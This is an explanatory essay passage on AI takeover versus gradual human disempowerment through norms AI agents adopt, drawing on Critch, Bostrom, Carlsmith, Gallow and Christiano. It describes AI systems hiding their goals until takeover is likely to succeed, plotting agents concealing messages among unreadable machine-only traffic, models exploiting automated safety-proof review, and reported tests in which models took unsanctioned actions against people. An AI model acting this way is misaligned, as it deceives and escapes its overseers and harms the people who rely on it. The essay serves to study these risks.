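In 2023, Critch presented an earlier form of the idea under the name "acausal normalcy". "Acausal" here means that nothing passes between the parties. Two civilisations too far apart ever to communicate could each still reason about what the other would do. Some writers had imagined that such civilisations might trade, with each making something the other values because it predicts that the other will do the same. Critch thought these one-to-one bargains mattered less than norms that a great many civilisations could work out separately, such as asking for consent before entering another's territory. In his view, human moral philosophers have long been doing something like this.

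Predictions about predictions seem to go round in circles, but Critch pointed to a result in logic, Payor's lemma, that avoids the problem. Let *x* stand for "everyone follows the norm", and let C stand for "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true". Suppose it is provable that all the agents will follow the norm if they can prove C. The reasoning then goes like this:

1. If *x* is true, C is true as well, because an if-then statement with a true conclusion is true.
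2. Anyone with a proof of *x* could therefore turn it into a proof of C.
3. A proof of C would lead every agent to follow the norm, which would make *x* true.
4. So if *x* is provable, *x* is true. This is C itself, and the first three steps have proved it.
5. The agents can find this proof too, so they all follow the norm.

The agents don't have to simulate one another, but they need reliable knowledge of how the others decide, which real agents rarely have. The proof also works for any norm. If *x* stood for "everyone uses the machine-only format", the agents would agree on that just as surely. This kind of logic can explain how agents come to agree, but not which norm they agree on. Critch strongly suspected that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey the norms he had in mind, and he didn't offer those norms as a solution to AI safety.

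### Should human norms always prevail?

AI agents may settle on norms that people would reject, but Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, asks whether people would always be right to reject them. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations elsewhere in a vast universe, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. These beings may have norms of their own, either because advanced minds tend to converge on them or because the beings model one another's choices.

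Bostrom argues that if such norms exist, people could have both prudential and moral reasons to respect them. If several people sharing a sleeping compartment want the window open, another traveller may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if that traveller is strong enough to shut it. The host might also know more about morality, since there is little reason to think that humans, with their peculiar evolutionary history, judge moral questions better than far more advanced minds. He concludes that people should aim to build a superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen", and that insisting on human norms at all costs could be arrogant.

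The paper is a draft, and Bostrom says it doesn't cover every relevant consideration. He also doesn't argue that people should give up on alignment. He notes that human wants are fairly easy to satisfy, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. The host might therefore prefer an AI with human goals to one that wants as much as it can get.

Someone who accepts that a host is likely still has good reasons to resist his conclusion. Nobody knows what the host's norms are, and Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than people at working them out, so people would have no way to check an AI system's claim that cosmic norms required them to step aside. Critch also expects widely shared norms to be tolerant, leaving each civilisation room to pursue its own idea of the good and condemning those that take over others by force. Bostrom's own comparisons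 are fairly mild, too. The traveller who leaves the window open keeps the bunk, and a new immigrant who obeys the local laws can still own a house, so both give way on some questions without losing all influence.

Still, Bostrom is right that a loss of human influence is not bad by definition. Most parents are glad to lose control over their children as the children grow up. If a city voted to let AI agents run its buses and could vote to reverse the decision, its residents would have less influence over the timetable but no cause for alarm. At the other extreme, if everyone starved while machines that felt nothing went on trading, that would be a catastrophe on almost any moral view.

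The hard cases are in between. Suppose people live long and comfortable lives but can never again change how their society works. Someone who cares only about welfare might accept this, while someone who values self-government would see it as a terrible loss. Or suppose people gradually die out and happier, wiser minds replace them. The successionists Critch describes would accept this, but most people would not. They can object without believing that humans are superior, since they may just want their children to have a future. A person can also value the new minds and still object that the people they replaced were never asked.

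How people lose their say also matters. If they hand over a decision after an informed debate, they have at least some evidence that the change is good. A drift into new conventions provides much less, since agents settle on a focal point because it is obvious and keep following a convention because everyone else does. If a million independent thinkers concluded that people should have less say, that would deserve serious attention, but even unanimous agreement among AI agents would prove little, because copies of one model would tend to agree whether they were right or wrong.

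## How the norm-based path compares with AI takeover

Most writing on catastrophic AI risk concerns systems that aim to gain power, which the agents discussed so far mostly do not. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "AI takeover" for cases where systems specifically aim to cause, take part in or benefit from the full disempowerment of humanity. He grants that people could in principle lose power even if no individual system were working towards it. That outcome might not need separate attention if better alignment would prevent it as well as takeover.

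### The argument for takeover

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, traces the argument to two claims in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, so a very capable system could have goals that nobody intended. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some steps, such as staying in operation, keeping the same goals, becoming more capable and acquiring resources, help achieve a wide range of goals. A system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could use more computers, and it would stop calculating if people switched it off. It would therefore have a reason to gather resources and remove anyone who might interfere.

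The system's gains would probably come at people's expense. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that one side can gain many kinds of power, such as military power, only if another side loses some. People would also use their own power to disable or correct a misaligned system, so the system would have a reason to take that power away first.

Carlsmith has set out what would have to be true for a takeover attempt to make sense to an AI system. His premises fall into three groups:

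1. The system can make plans and carry them out reliably, and it understands the world well enough to see how it could gain control.
2. It cares about results in the world, over a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and be of use.
3. Its incentives favour trying. This depends on its chance of success, what it would gain, how bad failure would be for it, what it could get by cooperating, and how strongly it objects to steps such as lying or killing.

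Companies are likely to supply most of the first two themselves, because a system that can run a business for a year has to plan and pursue results over that time. The third is less certain. Carlsmith observes that the classic arguments mostly assume that takeover would be easy, in which case the other incentives hardly matter.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at −100 and continued cooperation at 60. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is more than 60 only if *p* is above 80%. At 99%, it would try unless cooperation were worth at least 98. At 30%, it does better by cooperating and hiding its goals, because developers who discovered them would retrain it. Such a system would behave well in tests and at work until it was likely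 enough to succeed, so its good behaviour while weak would be poor evidence of what it would do later.

### An objection from decision theory

Gallow argues that instrumental convergence confuses what would be useful to have with what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because trying would take a lot of time and probably fail. Likewise, stockpiling resources would only delay a system whose sole goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible.

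Gallow imagines a superintelligent system whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. He finds that rationality alone would bias it towards options that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. Two of the biases can conflict, since a plan to gain power opens up more choices but has less predictable results, and Gallow said he had no idea which would be stronger in a particular decision. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

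The best reply is that developers don't pick goals at random. They train systems for long, open-ended jobs such as making a profit, and money and influence are much more useful for those than for a narrow job such as delivering milk. If there were millions of such systems, only a few would also have to be dangerous to create a risk of takeover.

But training can also make systems safer. Gallow notes that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want something strange. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), which Salib co-wrote, argues that language models have broadly human-like goals because they learn by imitating human text. It adds that newer models also learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which could make their ways of doing things less human. Gallow's objection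 therefore defeats the claim that almost any goal leads to catastrophe. A narrower argument about the goals that commercial training produces survives, but it needs evidence from real systems.

### Evidence and opinion in late 2026

In July 2026 cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, models took unsanctioned actions against real people who had no part in the tests, though no real-world harm resulted (AISI, 2026). Incidents like this show that current models sometimes override people to finish a task, which is very different from seeking lasting control. Some leading researchers nevertheless think takeover could be close. In lectures in Toronto in November, Paul Christiano warned of a "high risk" of AI takeover within three years, and called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview the same month,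 he put the risk over the next year alone nearer to 10% than 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, he said the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosts the lectures, said that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). These are informed judgements, but none comes from a model that others could check.

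### Sudden, gradual, deliberate, unintended

Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like* describes two kinds of catastrophe. In one, which he calls "going out with a whimper", AI makes society much better at pursuing whatever it can measure. A police force can bring down reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them, and a system that learns by trial and error will use whichever works. People fix such problems until the fixes themselves become too complicated for them to judge. Eventually they can no longer steer society, though there may never be a moment when most of them agree that things have gone wrong.

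In the other, "going out with a bang", training happens to produce some systems that seek influence. They do well in training because doing well is a good way to gain influence. Then a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack leaves people unable to recover if many automated systems fail at once, and the influence-seekers stop cooperating.

Christiano's "whimper" scenario looks more like the norm-based path than his "bang" scenario does, but only loosely. He presents both as problems that arise if nobody solves intent alignment, and his whimper includes systems that manipulate voters and capture regulators. The norm-based path also covers systems that do exactly what their users ask.

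In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) sorts risks by how they unfold. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or permanent decline. An accumulative risk builds through many smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic instability, which weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. She regards the two types as complementary, and wants people who work on extinction and people who work on everyday harms to stop treating their subjects as unrelated.

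Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI will cause several distinct harms, that their interaction will make the total much worse than the sum of the parts, and that the total could be catastrophic. The WannaCry cyberattack, for example, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and a similar attack would do more damage if false reports also kept patients from learning which hospitals were open. Bales deliberately assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that no AI agent has insatiable goals, so he is describing what could go wrong without a takeover. He aims to show only that this scenario is plausible enough to study.

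Accumulative risk and polycrisis both involve visible damage, whereas shared norms could displace people while prices fell, hospitals improved and nothing collapsed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the failure-mode analysis from October 2026, makes room for that. It separates an acute route, through a disaster, from a gradual one, through delegation and dependence, and argues that neither requires hostility. Its basic formula adds the two:

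chance of a permanent loss = (chance of a disaster) × (chance of not recovering from it) + (chance of a permanent loss without a disaster)

The analysis gives no estimates, so the numbers here are invented. If the chance of a disaster is 10% and the chance of not recovering from it is 20%, the chance of an unrecoverable disaster is 2%. If the chance of losing control gradually is 3%, the total risk is 5%, and someone who studied only disasters would miss more than half of it.

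Hostile intent, rather than speed, separates takeover from the norm-based path. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* notes that many alignment researchers worry mainly about millions or billions of copies of misaligned systems gradually eroding human control, which would be a slow takeover. In Critch's flash-war story, machines that nobody would call hostile kill everyone very quickly.

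### The two paths compared

| | AI takeover | Norm-based path |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Power over people, usually as a means to another goal | Ordinary tasks, with little or no weight on people's influence |
| How agents coordinate | One system acts alone, or several cooperate against people | Conventions, competition, imitation or similar reasoning |
| Speed | Possibly very fast once systems are strong enough | Probably years or decades |
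| Warning signs | Deception and unauthorised access, which capable systems may hide | Public and measurable, but easy to mistake for progress |
| Reversibility | The systems resist | Dependence and competition make reversal expensive |
| What intent alignment fixes | The main cause | Failures to serve the user, but not harm to outsiders or races between users |
| Who could intervene | Developers and governments, while they can still shut systems down | Regulators, standards bodies, and companies or states acting together |

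An agent's motive affects what an investigator could learn from its private reasoning. Someone who read the reasoning of an agent planning a takeover might discover the plan. The purchasing agents in the game with the auditor have no such plan, and their reasoning would show only that the machine-only format is faster, so the investigator would have to look at what the format does to people outside the deal.

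A takeover by many agents also needs secrecy. If each of ten agents independently has a 10% chance of exposing a plot, the chance that all stay silent is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 100 agents, it is less than 1 in 30,000. Copies of one model may all make the same choice, however, and then the chance of silence could stay near 90% no matter how many there are. Displacement through norms does not need secrecy, because agents can follow norms openly.

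The norm-based path is probably slower, because courts, companies and ministries first have to hand over their work to AI. Kulveit and colleagues caution that large social systems can change radically within a few years. But very fast AI progress would make takeover the more urgent problem. According to Patel, Christiano thinks there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Few institutions could reorganise around AI in that time. In his 2019 post, Christiano wrote that if progress were fast enough, he would expect something closer to the popular picture of a sudden takeover.

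The two paths have different warning signs. On the takeover path, early influence-seeking systems might fail in obvious ways, but Christiano notes that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that frightens them into acting. The signs of the norm-based path, such as the share of spending that no person approves, are easier to measure but harder to interpret. A rising share could mean that people are losing control or that they have found a good way to avoid paperwork.

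The upheaval Jedlička expects could come before any displacement, because people respond to what they think AI will do as well as to what it has done. Similarly, depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Early alarm would help only if it led to sensible measures. Christiano also expects public pressure for reform in his whimper scenario, but doubts it would be well directed.

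Both kinds of loss could become permanent, but for different reasons. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano compared AI systems to employees and said that once there are 100 billion of them, people can't undo the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would be against it. On the norm-based path, the agents might not resist, and people could keep trying, but reform could become harder as dependence grew. If a reform had a 20% chance of success each year, it would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten years. If growing dependence halved the yearly chance every year, the ten-year chance would be 35%, and nearly all of it would come from the first few attempts.

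The obvious response to an attempted takeover is to shut systems down, but a hostile system could make that difficult politically as well as technically. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that such a system could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. An ordinary person might then be unable to tell whether the trouble came from AI or from a government or company abusing it. On the norm-based path, people might argue just as much about who was to blame, and there might be no culprit. They would also need a different remedy, because shutting down one agent leaves the norm in place. A government could set a date for every agent to switch to readable records, much as Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day in 1967.

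### Would aligned AI prevent displacement?

One argument for ignoring the norm-based path is that AI systems will notice that people are losing influence and help prevent it if they are aligned, and the danger is takeover if they are not. In both cases, researchers should concentrate on alignment. Christiano's question about why an aligned company would ruin its own shareholders supports the claim about aligned systems.

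A misaligned system can do damage even if it is too weak, too short-sighted or too narrow to seize power. Pricing software that doesn't account for customers' interests has the wrong goal from the customers' point of view, but it only sets prices. Many such systems could gradually reduce people's influence without any of them attempting a takeover.

Whether aligned AI protects people depends on whom it serves. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) accepts that AGI with human goals would not disempower humanity, since that would conflict with those goals. But it warns that a few people with a near-monopoly on aligned AGI could dominate everyone else, because a system can be perfectly aligned with them and do nothing for anyone else. Sharing AI more widely would avoid that danger but create another, because systems that serve different people may compete.

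Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies each have an aligned AI adviser and could each hand their remaining human decisions to machines. Doing so earns a company 2 but weakens people's control over the economy, which costs the owners of all ten companies 0.5 each. Whatever the others do, a company is 1.5 better off if it automates. But if all ten automate, each gains 2 and loses 5, so every owner ends up 3 worse off. An honest adviser would explain all this and recommend an agreement. Without one, it would recommend automating, because that would serve its owner best.

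Good advisers would make agreements easier to reach. They could draft a contract that takes effect only when all ten companies sign, so that a company that refuses loses 3 instead of nothing, and they could check compliance with little effort. But a rival abroad might not sign. If one company stayed out and automated alone, it would gain 1.5 while the other nine lost 0.5 each. The contract also wouldn't protect people who own no shares.

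Another reply to the dilemma is that people's wishes can change. Suppose 90% of a town's residents want people to make its decisions, and each year 5% of the remaining supporters change their minds because machines have been quicker and more polite than people. After 12 years, fewer than half still want people in charge. An assistant that follows the majority's wishes would oppose the handover at first but help with it after those 12 years, without deceiving anyone.

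Sharma and colleagues distinguish deferring to an AI system from being disempowered by it, and the residents may reasonably have changed their minds. But their views might also have changed because AI systems wrote most of what they read. Intent alignment doesn't separate these cases, because in both the system does what people currently want.

How far the dilemma holds therefore depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that systems protect everyone's ability to change course, and they are strong enough to get agreements enforced, the first half is sound. But it is then nearly true by definition, since a system that let people lose that ability would not count as aligned. If "aligned" means only that each system serves its own user, the dilemma holds where the user can avoid the danger alone, as in Christiano's oxygen example, but fails where safety depends on what rivals do, where the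 victims have no AI system of their own, or where the users' wishes have themselves shifted.

### How one path can lead to the other

Dependence on AI that builds up without hostile intent would make a later takeover easier. The system in the earlier example cooperates when its chance of taking over successfully is 30%. If courts, banks and armies come to rely on AI for reasons unrelated to that system, its chance might rise to 85%. An attempt would then be worth 70 to it, more than the 60 it gets by cooperating, even though its goals haven't changed.

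Such a takeover could be quiet. Christiano imagines military leaders who issue an order and find that nothing happens. They panic and try to respond, but their response must go through the same automated systems. He also describes "bloodless revolutions" in which influence-seeking systems stay within the law. Those systems would have hostile intent as defined here, even though every step looked like normal business.

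Accepted norms could also make a hostile agent harder to find. Suppose one of 10,000 agents is plotting against people and sends messages that no person can read. If only ten honest agents also send unreadable messages, an investigator has to examine at most 11 agents to find the plotter. If 9,000 honest agents send them because they have adopted a machine-only convention, with no intent to hide anything, the investigator may have to examine as many as 9,001. Broad access to files and permission to act without approval would likewise stop looking suspicious once every agent had them.

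AI systems can also misuse norms of good conduct. Christiano argues that if people give more influence to systems that seem helpful and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence. Automating the checks on these systems doesn't necessarily help, because some of the automated checkers may seek influence too.

Safety research may combine the norm-based path with takeover. Carlsmith thinks AI systems may briefly be able to do very valuable alignment work before they are able to take over. Christiano also hopes AI systems will work out how to keep superintelligence under control, since he gives no single current approach better than even odds. If that happens, people will depend on AI for the work that is supposed to keep AI safe. Suppose AI systems write and approve the safety proofs, and people stop reading them because the approvals have always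 been sound. A misaligned model that both writes and reviews proofs could then exploit this habit, even though nobody set it up for the model's benefit.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a catastrophe could also speed up disempowerment. For example, a government might respond to an AI-caused emergency by handing more decisions to faster machines. A failed takeover might instead frighten people into keeping control of institutions they had been about to automate.

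### Forecasts that weigh the two

Christiano's forecast does not clearly separate the two paths. In his Toronto lecture, he defined takeover as a situation where AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. The definition doesn't specify how the systems gained control, so indifferent agents whose norms nobody could change might meet it. His three-year horizon, however, suggests he mainly has a deliberate seizure of control in mind.

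Critch roughly separates the two paths in his forecast and gives more weight to automated industry than to losing control of early AGI. His forecast is hard to compare with Christiano's because Critch counts only human extinction, over several decades, while Christiano counts loss of control whether or not anyone dies.

An AI takeover in the next few years would leave no time for slow displacement through norms, so reducing the risk of takeover can raise the risk of displacement. If the chance of an early takeover is 50%, and the chance of eventual displacement is 40% without one, the overall chance of displacement is 20%. If better safeguards cut the takeover risk to 10%, the chance of displacement rises to 36%, because people are more likely to be alive and in charge when it begins. If those safeguards included a slowdown in AI development, the 40% might fall too, since governments would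 have more time to set rules before their own offices depended on AI.
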